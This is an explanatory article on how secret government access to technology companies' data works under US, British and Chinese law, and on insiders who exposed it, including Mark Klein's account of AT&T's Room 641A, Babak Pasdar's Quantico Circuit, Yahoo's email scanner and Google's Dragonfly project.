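# Whistleblowing inside large technology companies as a check on undisclosed government access

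## What is undisclosed government access, and why do companies stay silent about it?

Undisclosed government access is a government's use of a technology company's data, systems or services without anyone telling the company's users or the public. It can involve a copy of one customer's email, a standing feed of messages from thousands of accounts, a hidden weakness in a product, or a contract whose real purpose is secret. Governments want the secrecy mostly because a suspect who learns of the surveillance can change phones. Companies stay silent because the law often forbids them to speak, because they could lose customers or contracts by speaking, and sometimes because they do not know about the access.

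Some of their employees may know about the access, however, and may object to it. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor of the company concerned. This definition excludes the most famous figure in the field, Edward Snowden, who in 2013 gave journalists documents about PRISM, the US programme for collecting data from large internet companies. He worked for a contractor of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, not for any of the companies that supplied the data.

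### Five kinds of access

A government can compel access, receive it as a favour, buy it, steal it, or get it from someone on the company's staff. The number of employees who could notice varies a good deal with the method.

Compelled access begins with a legally binding demand, often accompanied by a gag order, which is a legal duty not to reveal that the demand exists. Few people will notice the demand besides the lawyers who receive it and the engineers who carry it out. The people in the know are those who know both that the access exists and what it is for. Managers can keep most engineers out of this group by having each build one piece of the system without learning its purpose, which is called compartmentalisation.

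Companies also give the government access voluntarily. US law lets a provider hand over messages without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, and executives may offer more than that out of patriotism or to gain goodwill. Voluntary access may come without a gag order, and it then stays secret because of the employer's own confidentiality rules or because the government has classified the arrangement.

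Sales to governments are the kind of access most visible to employees. Sales staff, support engineers and accountants all know that a ministry or an army has bought cloud computing or analysis software. But they often cannot see how the customer uses it, so an insider may know about the contract for years without knowing anything worth reporting.

When an agency taps a cable or breaks into a server, nobody at the company knows at first. In 2013 the *Washington Post* reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's, without either company's agreement. Security engineers may find traces, but these look much like the traces of any other intrusion, and it is hard to prove which state is responsible.

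A government can also gain access through an employee who secretly works for it. In 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Colleagues can catch such an employee by checking who opened which accounts, and they can report it to management, which has good reason to listen. Speaking up is hardest when management itself is part of the arrangement, as it is when access is compelled, volunteered or sold.

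Compelled, paid and voluntary access overlap in practice. US agencies pay companies for help they are compelled to give, and a company may volunteer access it expects officials to demand anyway.

### How a secret demand reaches a company

The best-documented route for such access is Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008 to let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The section has since lapsed, but demands issued under it still bind the companies. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) sets out the steps. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote a certification describing how the agencies would choose targets, limit what they kept about Americans, and search what they had collected. They submitted it to the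 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges sit in secret. The judges either ordered changes or approved the surveillance for up to a year. Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the court authorised the programme as a whole rather than ruling on each target.

Officials then send directives to the companies that carry or store communications. The agencies pick out targets by the phone numbers or email addresses they use. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary from the privacy community anoni.net. Under the statute, a company must help in a way that protects the secrecy of the collection, and must keep any records of it under security procedures that the government approves. Companies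 commonly leave the work to a few lawyers and engineers with security clearances. These employees see an address and a demand but not why the agency wants the address, so they have little information to work with if they suspect abuse.

A company that thinks a directive is unlawful can challenge it, but only before the same secret court, so the public may not know that it objected. The government can ask the judges to order compliance and to punish a refusal as contempt. Yahoo challenged a directive in 2008, under a forerunner of Section 702, and lost. The government had sought to fine it $250,000 a day. The appeal court left out the company's name when it published its opinion in January 2009, and the public learned only in 2013 that Yahoo had fought the case.

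Compliance also protects companies from lawsuits. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal law lets customers sue a provider that improperly discloses their communications, but a provider acting on a directive is immune from suit. Obeying quietly is therefore the legally safe course even without a gag order. Companies also can't say much about the scale of their compliance, because they may publish the number of national security demands they receive only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499.

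In 2024 Congress let the government compel more kinds of companies to help with surveillance. In testimony for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Elizabeth Goitein (2026) described those now covered as "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations. The new definition covers service providers with access to the equipment that carries or stores communications, with some exceptions such as hotels and restaurants. On its face, that could include a data centre's landlord. If the government went to the landlord, staff at the company whose users it was watching might see no sign of it.

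A Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) official can issue a national security letter without a judge reviewing it first. The FBI can use it to demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, but not the content of messages. If the official certifies that disclosure could cause harm, for instance to an investigation, the recipient may tell only a lawyer and the employees whose help it needs, and must warn them that the gag binds them too. The FBI can also ask the recipient to name the employees it told, which gives investigators a short list to start with if the secret gets out.

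Since 2015, the recipient of a national security letter has been able to make the FBI defend the letter's gag order before a judge. Before that, a gag could last for years. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet provider in New York, received a letter in 2004 and could not say so publicly until 2010.

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British minister can give an operator, such as a messaging or cloud company, a technical capability notice. The notice requires the company to be able to supply data when it receives a warrant, but does not itself demand any data. The required capabilities can include removing encryption that the company itself applied. The minister has to consult the company first, a senior judge has to approve the notice, and the company can ask for a review. Neither the company nor anyone working for it may disclose that the notice exists without the minister's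 permission, so employees have a statutory duty of silence on top of anything in their contracts. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received such a notice for its customers' encrypted backups. Two weeks later Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users, without confirming that any notice existed.

Demands to change a product probably bring more people into the secret than demands for stored records. One lawyer and one engineer can copy an account, but with end-to-end encryption, where only the users hold the keys, a company has little to copy. When a grand jury subpoenaed the messaging service Signal in an ordinary criminal case in October 2026, Signal could supply only the dates when the user created the account and last connected. To get more, a government would need the service redesigned, which would involve designers, reviewers and testers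 who ask questions.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 has far less procedure. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The law prescribes no form for a request and gives a company no court in which to contest one, only a right to complain to the authorities about abuses. The scope of the duty is disputed. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, has relied on a legal opinion that it need not plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the wording matters less than the lack of any real means of refusing. The secrecy duty covers everyone, including employees, from the start, without anyone having to serve them with an order.

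### Section 702 since June 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because lawmakers could not agree on the terms of renewal, according to *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026). Democratic support had collapsed that spring after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official, to temporarily lead the intelligence director's office, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

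The surveillance continued after the lapse. Congress had provided that existing orders and directives would run until their own expiry dates, and the court had approved a new one-year certification in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Some lawmakers worried that companies would go to court and stop supplying data in the meantime. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. Precedent is against the companies, because the judges in Yahoo's case held that directives stayed in force after the law under which officials had issued them expired. The companies also keep their immunity from lawsuits. As of early December 2026, they therefore owe the government the same help and silence as they did before the lapse.

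It is unclear what will happen after March. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Six days before the expiry, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap. Companies that helped under such an order might find it hard to tell whether their help was required or voluntary.

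In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds has described a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants it done before the new Congress sits in January, since he expects "a very different 702" to emerge after that. A coalition opposes them, and *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026) announced its letter of 12 November, which 26 other groups also signed. The coalition wants officials to get a warrant before they search the collected data for Americans' messages. It also wants the government to stop buying personal information from data brokers, the plainest example of companies selling access. By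 4 December Congress had not acted.

The FISA court's March ruling remains secret. Senator Ron Wyden, who has pressed for its release, says the judges found "major compliance problems". CyberScoop reports that the ruling barred the government from using certain tools to analyse communications, and that the Justice Department is appealing. The legal deadline for declassifying the opinion passed in September, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). Most of what the public knows about the ruling comes from members of Congress and their aides.

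An employee at a provider can reveal that data goes to the government, but only people in government are placed to see any later misuse, because the data is analyzed on government computers after it leaves the company. The FBI's searches for Americans' messages also happen there. By the FBI's own count, these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, though the Brennan Center says the bureau has not tracked them all, so the real number may be much higher.

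### Ways of breaking the silence

A whistleblower is an insider who reports what they believe to be wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, such as a manager, a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist. Whistleblowers may be named or anonymous. A leak is any unauthorised disclosure, whatever the motive, so an anonymous source may be a whistleblower, or may be settling a score or helping a rival. Whether a source is named matters to the public because a named witness can testify and answer questions. A company can deny an anonymous account, or decline to comment, and wait for public interest to fade. Employees who speak, named or not, face legal risks that vary greatly with whom they tell.

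Many who object do neither. They resign, give a bland reason or none, and keep the secret. This leaves one fewer dissenter among the people who know, and outsiders learn nothing, so it is hard for users to tell the resignation apart from consent.

Companies sometimes refuse government demands publicly. In 2016 Apple published a letter to its customers explaining why it would not write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple could do this because the court order was public. Under a gag order, publishing the same letter would have been an offence or contempt of court. Public refusals therefore happen mostly where secrecy is weakest, and they are poor evidence of how companies behave under strict secrecy.

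When access is secret, how likely is an insider to reveal it, how soon, and with what effect? The likelihood depends on how many people know and on the leak rate *p*, the chance that any one of them exposes the secret in a given year. Timing matters separately because a disclosure twenty years late may inform historians without protecting any users. Even a prompt disclosure can fail if the government denies it or legislators respond by legalizing the practice.

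## Which insiders exposed secret US surveillance at their own companies?

In the best-documented American cases, people found the government access while doing routine maintenance or security work, and management had not told them about it. Mark Klein found it at AT&T, Babak Pasdar at a wireless carrier, and a security team at Yahoo. The public heard about these discoveries between 17 months and four and a half years later.

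### Mark Klein and Room 641A

Klein had been a technician at the American telephone and internet company AT&T for about twenty years when an email in the summer of 2002 told his San Francisco office to expect a visitor from the NSA. He answered the door to the man, who had come to interview one of his colleagues. In Frontline's *Mark Klein*, an interview recorded in January 2007 for American public television, he recalled finding the visit odd because the NSA was not supposed to spy inside the United States. That autumn he heard that the colleague was working on a new room in another AT&T building, on Folsom Street.

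Klein saw Room 641A from outside in January 2003, on a tour of the building. A workman fitting the lock told him that he and the others could not go in. Only one technician, a management employee whom the NSA had cleared, could enter. The other technicians resented this partly because their union contract gave them the job of installing telecommunications equipment.

In October 2003 AT&T moved Klein to Folsom Street and put him in charge of its internet room, one floor above the secret room, 641A. He asked a technician who was about to retire whether the secret room was for listening to phone calls. "No. Internet," the technician answered, and showed him a cabinet of optical splitters. Fibre-optic cables carry data as light, and a splitter divides the light so that each branch carries a full copy of the data. One branch continued to its normal destination and the other ran down to the secret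 room.

Splitters also weaken the signal, which can make a circuit fail, so the secret kept coming up during ordinary repairs. When Klein phoned a technician elsewhere about a faulty splitter, she told him offices in Seattle, San Diego, Los Angeles and San Jose were having the same trouble. A talkative specialist who serviced the rooms showed him keys for other sites on the West Coast. The specialist once took Klein into Room 641A for about two minutes while fetching a part. Klein saw rows of humming cabinets with ordinary labels, and nobody at work.

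Klein's proof was a set of wiring instructions that technicians had left lying around, one of them on top of a router. He described them in a statement he wrote in January 2004, later published as *AT&T Whistle-Blower's Evidence*. A 60-page document from December 2002 included a diagram of the light signal being split, with one part going to a "secure room". A 44-page document from January 2003 gave the steps for inserting splitters into live circuits. A third listed 16 peering links, the connections between AT&T's network and those of other companies, that AT&T had rerouted through the splitters in February 2003. The copies therefore included the traffic of people who had never been AT&T customers. Klein had never heard of one machine on the room's equipment list, the Narus STA 6400, so he looked it up on Google. It analyses large volumes of internet traffic as it passes.

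The documents were strong evidence that AT&T was copying a great deal of traffic into a locked room, but weaker evidence of what happened to it there. Klein connected the room to the NSA based on the visit, the clearance rule and what colleagues had told him. He never saw what the machines did with the data.

He was afraid of the government and of losing his job, and for two years he told no one who could act. He wrote his statement, retired in May 2004, added notes that September and put the papers in a drawer.

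In December 2005 the *New York Times* reported that President Bush had let the NSA monitor the international calls and emails of people inside the United States without warrants. The newspaper's main source was Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department official, as the computer scientist Matt Blaze noted when Tamm's name came out three years later. The first disclosure thus came from inside the government. Klein expected the rest to come out without him, but officials went on television to threaten anyone with a security clearance who talked. Klein had no clearance, and he decided that it was up to him to speak out.

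On 20 January 2006 Klein walked unannounced into the San Francisco office of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, carrying some of the documents. *Declaration of Kevin S. Bankston* (2006) is a sworn account of the interview that followed. EFF's lawyers were already looking into a case, and Cindy Cohn, then the group's legal director, explains in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'* why they needed Klein. Several people had already told EFF in confidence about domestic mass surveillance, and friends in the industry had hinted at it, but none of those who approached the group would go on the record or hand over documents. These private disclosures had no effect on the surveillance.

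EFF sued AT&T on behalf of the company's customers on 31 January, in *Hepting v. AT&T*. Klein agreed to be a witness and handed over the complete documents on 28 February.

Klein had less success with the press and with officials. He told McMillan (2009), in *The NSA wiretapping story nobody wanted*, that he began working with the *Los Angeles Times* in late January, that the paper showed his material to the government in February, and that it told him at the end of March it had dropped the story. According to Ross and Walter (2007), in *Whistle-blower Had to Fight NSA, LA Times to Tell Story*, Klein blamed the decision on John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, and General Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA. The paper's editor, Dean Baquet, confirmed that he had talked to both men but denied that government pressure had influenced him. He said he and his managing editor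 could not tell from the technical documents what was going on.

The *New York Times* showed the documents to outside experts and published a story in April. That makes Baquet's explanation seem weak, though the New York paper had an easier decision because EFF had filed Klein's evidence in court on 31 March. Klein also approached a privacy group in Washington, which did nothing, and the office of Dianne Feinstein, his senator and a member of the intelligence committee. Her chief attorney asked him detailed questions and promised to get back to him, but never did.

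The government's lawyers first had to decide whether the papers were secret. When Cohn told the Justice Department what EFF had filed, one of its lawyers warned her that unmarked documents could still be classified and that it might be illegal for her to have these. EFF sent copies to Washington by secure fax. According to *Brief of Amicus Curiae Mark Klein* (Klein, 2006), the department had the papers for at least four days and did not object to EFF filing them under seal. Nobody had told Klein that what he saw at work was classified. AT&T's compartmentalisation had kept him out of the room and left him with no secrecy agreement with the government to break.

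AT&T asked the judge to make EFF return the documents, and it threatened to sue Klein but never did. In May 2006 the government asked to join the case, and Negroponte invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. AT&T said in June that the law did not permit it to comment on the allegations, and that it gave customer information to the government only as the law authorised. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny that the rooms existed.

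### What Congress and the courts did with Klein's evidence

In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Pernot's *The NSA and the Telecoms* quotes Walker's finding that no reasonable company could have thought the "alleged domestic dragnet" legal. AT&T and the government appealed, and the Bush administration asked Congress to protect the companies.

Klein went to Washington in November 2007 to argue against retroactive immunity for the phone companies. ABC News' *Big Brother Spying on Americans' Internet Data?* (2007) reported that he told a press conference there he believed AT&T had 15 to 20 such rooms around the country. According to EFF, he briefed numerous congressional staff and at least two senators, one of whom, Chris Dodd, praised him on the Senate floor. Congress nevertheless granted the immunity in July 2008, in the same law that created Section 702.

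Under the immunity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Attorney General could have a lawsuit dismissed by certifying to the judge that the alleged surveillance had not happened, that it was legal, or that the president had authorised it. The judge could reject the certificate only if substantial evidence did not support it. If the Attorney General asked for secrecy, the judge could not reveal which ground the government had relied on. A customer could therefore lose without finding out whether AT&T had copied their email.

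Attorney General Michael Mukasey supplied the certificate in September 2008, and Walker dismissed the customers' claims against the phone companies in June 2009. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011. In October 2012 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which ended *Hepting* almost seven years after Klein's visit.

Because the immunity covered companies and not the government, EFF had meanwhile sued the NSA itself. The complaint in *Jewel v. National Security Agency* (2008) challenged an alleged programme of "dragnet communications surveillance" and used Klein's evidence again. The case lasted nearly 14 years but never reached trial, and no public court ever decided whether the copying at Folsom Street was legal. In 2015 Judge Jeffrey White ruled that Klein could not establish from his own knowledge what the secure room contained or what it was for, and that the government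 could not fully defend itself without revealing state secrets. He dismissed the rest of the case in 2019, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in June 2022.

The 2015 ruling shows a difficulty with relying on people like Klein. He felt able to speak partly because he had no clearance, but without one he could not learn enough to satisfy the court. The technician who could have testified about the inside of the room risked prosecution if he did.

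Seven years before Snowden, Klein gave the public a detailed account of how the NSA was accessing internet traffic. Documents from Snowden published in August 2015 confirmed that AT&T had helped the agency extensively. But Congress responded to Klein's disclosure by shielding the companies and legalizing much of the surveillance. EFF acknowledged in its obituary of Klein that it had not yet ended the spying.

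### Babak Pasdar and the Quantico Circuit

In September 2003, Pasdar, a computer security consultant, was leading a team replacing the firewalls at a major wireless carrier. A firewall controls which outside connections can reach a company's internal systems. The team was moving the carrier's offices and affiliates onto the new equipment one by one, and two consultants who had been with the carrier for years wanted to skip a site. Emptywheel's *Dude, That's What They Want* (2008), a post on a national-security blog, quotes at length from the affidavit in which Pasdar described what followed and called the consultants C1 and C2.

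C1 told him that the site was the "Quantico Circuit", a line carrying 45 megabits a second, and that it should have no firewall. Quantico, in Virginia, is the centre of the FBI's electronic surveillance work. As a compromise, Pasdar suggested routing the line through the firewall with no restrictions, so that the carrier would at least have a record of what passed over it. C1 didn't think "that is what they want". When Pasdar kept pressing, the carrier's director of security drove to the data centre that evening and told him to forget about the circuit and move on, or the director would find somebody who would. When Pasdar then pointed out to C1 that the carrier put firewalls between itself and its own offices but was leaving a third party's line open, C1 answered, "Dude, that's what they want."

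According to the affidavit, the line reached the billing, text-messaging and fraud-detection systems and nearly everything else in the data centre. Pasdar believed nobody was logging its use, and his tests had shown that the carrier's logging system missed up to 75% of the records it should have collected.

His evidence was a sworn account, from memory, of an evening more than four years earlier. He could describe how the carrier had set up the circuit, but he did not know who used it or for what. In Democracy Now!'s *Telecom Whistleblower Discovers Circuit that Allows Access to All Systems*, he said he did not know where the information went. He wanted Congress to find out who operated the circuit and who had paid for it.

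Accounts differ on when Pasdar came forward. *Telco Spying Accusations Widen* (Mark, 2008) dates his affidavit to 28 February 2008. The Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, sent it to congressional offices in the first week of March, while the House of Representatives was debating immunity for the phone companies, and *Wired* reported it the same week. A timeline from the ACLU, the American civil liberties group, gives 8 April, the day the *Washington Post* ran an article about the FBI's circuits. The Tech Worker Handbook, a guide for employees considering speaking out, says Pasdar testified to Congress in January 2006. That is probably a mistake, since the reports of March 2008 present him as a new whistleblower and mention no earlier testimony. The confusion may come from his conversations with the lawyers who sued Verizon and other phone companies in 2006,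 which took place before they filed their case. The public therefore heard from him after a delay of about four and a half years, although he had told some outsiders within about two and a half.

Pasdar had signed a nondisclosure agreement and would not name the carrier. The 2006 lawsuit describes a nearly identical line and attributes it to Verizon Wireless, and the handbook also identifies the company as Verizon. Pasdar may have been the lawsuit's source, which weakens the resemblance as confirmation, though he said he had not named any company to the lawyers.

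A Verizon spokesman told *Wired* that he could neither confirm nor deny the arrangement and that it sounded classified. An FBI official told the *Washington Post* that no such circuit existed and that every telecom line at Quantico ran one way, from the carrier to the bureau.

Part of what Pasdar saw may have an innocent explanation. The New York Sun's *Privacy in Question Over FBI Data Transfers*, a reprint of the *Post*'s article, explains that a 1994 law required phone companies to build interception capabilities into their systems. The FBI then linked the largest companies to Quantico and about 40 of its other offices. When a company receives a government order about a suspect, its technicians can send the data over the link with a click. Such a link could explain the circuit's name and the consultants' evasiveness.

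It would not account for the carrier's refusal to keep logs. Pasdar argued that lawful interception requires careful records so that investigators can show where their evidence came from. But an open firewall does not prove that anyone at the other end used it. The same article quotes Al Gidari, a lawyer who handled wiretap orders for phone companies, who said that officials still depended on someone at the company to send them location updates every 15 minutes. This suggests that the FBI could not get at least that kind of data on its own. An inspection of the carrier's equipment could have settled the matter, but no inquiry published one.

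The affidavit got Congress's attention. On 6 March 2008, three Democratic chairmen in the House wrote to their colleagues that they should not "vote in the dark" on immunity, as EFF reported that day. In *Groups Urge Further Investigation of Telecom's Actions Before Any Vote* (2008), 34 organisations asked for hearings on who was at the other end of the line and whether the carrier had charged for it. On 14 March the House passed a surveillance bill without immunity. It is hard to say how much Pasdar contributed to that, since many members already opposed immunity. The House accepted immunity in June, and the law took effect in July.

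### The email scanner at Yahoo

Early in 2015 Yahoo's legal team received a classified government demand to search incoming email for a particular string of characters. The public learned of it on 4 October 2016 from a Reuters report, which also appeared as Fortune's *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions* (2016). According to Reuters, the chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and the general counsel, Ron Bell, chose to comply, partly because they expected to lose a challenge, as Yahoo had in an earlier case. They had the company's email engineers write a program that searched all incoming mail, for hundreds of millions of accounts, and stored messages containing the string for officials to collect remotely. Surveillance experts told Reuters they knew of no previous instance of an American internet company searching all arriving messages for a spy agency.

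Mayer and Bell did not involve the security team. The team found the program in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and thought hackers had broken in. That was reasonable, since unfamiliar software was copying customers' messages and holding them for someone outside the company. Security staff look for such software, so a company that hides a scanner from them has to expect them to find it.

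Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer, resigned when he learned that Mayer had approved the program. Reuters' sources said he told his staff that she had left him out of a decision that hurt users' security, and that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails. In June he announced that he was joining Facebook and did not mention any problem at Yahoo. But his team knew about the scanner and that he had resigned over it. Reuters published its report 17 months after the team discovered the scanner.

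The sources remained anonymous, and nobody published the demand or the program. Early copies of the story cite two former employees and a third person. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a version that cites three former employees and a fourth person, so Reuters seems to have added a source after first publication. Joseph Menn, who reported the story, had spent two months on Klein's documents at the *Los Angeles Times* ten years earlier.

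Yahoo first replied only that it was "a law abiding company" and complied with US law. It then called the article "misleading" and said that it interpreted every government request narrowly and that the scanning described "does not exist on our systems". The company did not say which details were wrong. Its denial was in the present tense, while Reuters had described a program installed in 2015. Google and Microsoft denied ever doing anything similar.

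Some technologists doubted the story for other reasons. Robert Graham, a security researcher, thought it too vague to show that Yahoo had done anything wrong. Declan McCullagh, a former journalist, suggested that the government had only given Yahoo classified signatures of malicious software to look for. The next day the *New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, reported that the FISA court had ordered Yahoo to look for a digital signature that a state-sponsored terrorist group used in its communications, and that the company had adapted its existing spam and malware filter to do so. The officials also said that the collection had stopped. The search they described was narrower than many readers of the Reuters story had assumed, but their account supports the central claim that Yahoo had secretly scanned its customers' incoming mail for the government. Later that month Bell publicly asked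 the Director of National Intelligence to say whether such an order existed and, if so, to declassify it. The government has not published one.

Yahoo's published statistics had given no hint of the scanning. TechCrunch's *Yahoo scanned users' email for U.S. intelligence agencies* (2016) cites the company's report that the government requested content from between 21,000 and 21,499 accounts under FISA in the first half of 2015. That range could be accurate if Yahoo counted only the accounts whose messages it handed over, not those it merely searched.

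The report had little visible effect on the law. Senator Wyden said the government had a duty to tell the public if it was now searching for more than email addresses and similar identifiers, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called the demand unconstitutional, but Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018. If the officials were right that the scanning had already stopped, the disclosure also came too late to protect the people whose mail Yahoo had searched.

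### Was Klein the only one?

In January 2015 The Baffler's *Where Are Silicon Valley's Surveillance Whistleblowers?* claimed that Klein was the only person employed in the technology or telecoms industries who had ever blown the whistle on his company's cooperation with government surveillance. This was an exaggeration even then, because Pasdar had come forward seven years earlier. Although Pasdar was a contractor and did not name the carrier, he had worked inside its network and risked a lawsuit by speaking.

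In Salon's *Is the NSA spying on U.S. Internet traffic?* (2006), two other former AT&T employees anonymously described a secret room at the company's network centre in Bridgeton, Missouri, which admitted only government officials and AT&T staff with top-secret clearance. One of Klein's documents listed the Bridgeton centre as the office that would issue the work ticket for installing the San Francisco splitters. This shows that staff at Bridgeton knew about the San Francisco work, but it doesn't prove that Bridgeton had a secret room too.

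In 2006 a lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the phone company Qwest, said that the government had asked for customers' call records in the autumn of 2001 and that Nacchio had refused because it offered no warrant or other legal authority. Nacchio was awaiting trial for insider trading at the time and had reason to present himself as wronged by the government. Because he had refused, the statement exposed a request but not cooperation by his own company, so the Baffler could fairly leave it out.

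The claim holds up better in a narrower form. When the Baffler wrote, and in the Yahoo case the following year, the companies could no longer fire the insiders who spoke to the press. Klein, the only one of these insiders to give his own name, the company's name and internal documents, did so 20 months after he retired. Pasdar's contract had ended by the time he signed his affidavit. The Bridgeton workers had left AT&T, and the Yahoo employees whom Reuters cited had left Yahoo.

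The Baffler also wrote that Klein's letters and calls went unanswered for years, but his own account contradicts this. He kept quiet for the first two years, and the *New York Times* published his evidence less than four months after he decided to act, around the turn of 2006. Klein told McMillan that other AT&T employees didn't come forward because they were afraid of losing their jobs, and that those with clearances were also afraid of prosecution.

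## What have insiders revealed about dealings with other governments?

Employees who exposed dealings with foreign governments often still held the jobs they described, unlike the insiders in the AT&T, wireless-carrier and Yahoo cases. This is probably partly because revealing an American surveillance programme may lead to prosecution, while the usual risks of revealing an employer's plans for Beijing are dismissal and a lawsuit.

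### Google's censored search engine for China

Google closed its censored Chinese search service in 2010, citing censorship and attempts to hack activists' email accounts. On 1 August 2018 The Intercept, an American investigative news site, revealed that the company was building a new one, code-named Dragonfly. The app would have hidden banned websites and returned no results for certain search terms. It would also have helped the Chinese state monitor users, because it linked their searches to phone numbers and relied on a Chinese partner company whose data centres the security agencies could access. Google was preparing this access, but Dragonfly never launched, so no users were affected.

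The first source was anonymous and supplied internal documents marked confidential. They said they acted because they opposed companies and governments "collaborating in the oppression of their people", and that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about the project. Gallagher (2018) later reported in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* that about 300 people had worked on it.

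Executives began discussing Dragonfly, Google's secret China project, in 2016 and brought in engineers early in 2017. They took unusual steps to keep it quiet, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). They often avoided written notes at high-level meetings. Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, let the teams talk to one another only through his own staff. Managers told some employees they would lose their jobs if they discussed the project with colleagues outside it. The teams also could not raise Dragonfly directly with the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, or with Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who later told employees he had known nothing about it until the press reported it.

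Employees responsible for raising objections were among the first to know about the project. In January 2017 Google assigned the privacy review to Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had been there for 14 years. His report concluded that Google would become part of the Chinese state's system of policing and surveillance, with little or no legal means of refusing its requests. He planned to present it to Pichai and other leaders, but the meeting took place in June 2017 without anyone telling him or the security team. He left Google that year for another job. In November 2018, months after the project became public, Zunger spoke on the record, and three colleagues who still worked at Google anonymously supported his account. Six to eight privacy and security specialists had understood the danger in detail, but for more than a year none of them told the public.

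Other insiders confirmed the first story within days. Google cut off employees' access to documents about the project, according to The Intercept's *Google Struggles to Contain Employee Uproar Over China Censorship Plans* (2018), but new insiders were already talking to Reuters, the *New York Times* and several other news organisations. One spoke to the French news agency AFP for *Googlers bristle at censoring search for China* (2018). On an internal forum, an employee who had asked to leave the project wrote that it was "just as bad as the leak mentions". This confirmation mattered because Google said only that it did not comment on speculation about its plans.

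Pichai first defended the project publicly in October, calling it an experiment. In December he told a House committee that Google had no plans to launch a search service in China, but he conceded that more than 100 people had at one point worked on one, as The Intercept (2018) reported. Google has admitted that Dragonfly existed but has never accepted that a launch was close. In a leaked transcript of a staff meeting, however, the head of search, Ben Gomes, spoke of launching between January and April 2019.

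Work on Dragonfly stopped because press coverage set off a dispute inside Google. The project's engineers had been collecting real search queries from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, and using them to work out which results to censor. Google's privacy staff should have reviewed this, but they learned of it from The Intercept's reporting in August. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) describes how they then confronted the executives in charge. Google withdrew the data, which one source called integral to the project, and by December it had moved several groups of engineers to other work. Through the leak, both the public and the employees with the standing to obstruct Dragonfly learned about it.

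Some staff did not believe that Dragonfly was over. Employees who had never worked on the project could see its code on Google's systems, and they counted about 500 changes in December and more than 400 across January and February, according to The Intercept (2019). The changes may only have come from people finishing their work. Six employees resigned that winter, some at least partly over Dragonfly. In July 2019 a Google vice-president, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate hearing that the company had terminated the project (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*, 2019).

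### Foreign agents on Twitter's staff

The strongest evidence in these foreign cases comes from a trial that no whistleblower started. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison* summarises what prosecutors proved against Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. In December 2014 a Saudi official gave him a watch, which he later valued at $42,000 when he tried to sell it online. After receiving the watch, he began looking up private details of several accounts, including that of a prominent critic of the royal family. Two payments of $100,000 followed.

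The jury that convicted Abouammo of acting as a foreign agent acquitted him on five fraud counts, according to Axios' *Former Twitter employee convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022). In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for giving the FBI a false invoice because prosecutors had tried him for it in the wrong state. The ruling did not affect the foreign-agent conviction, according to the Miami Herald's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

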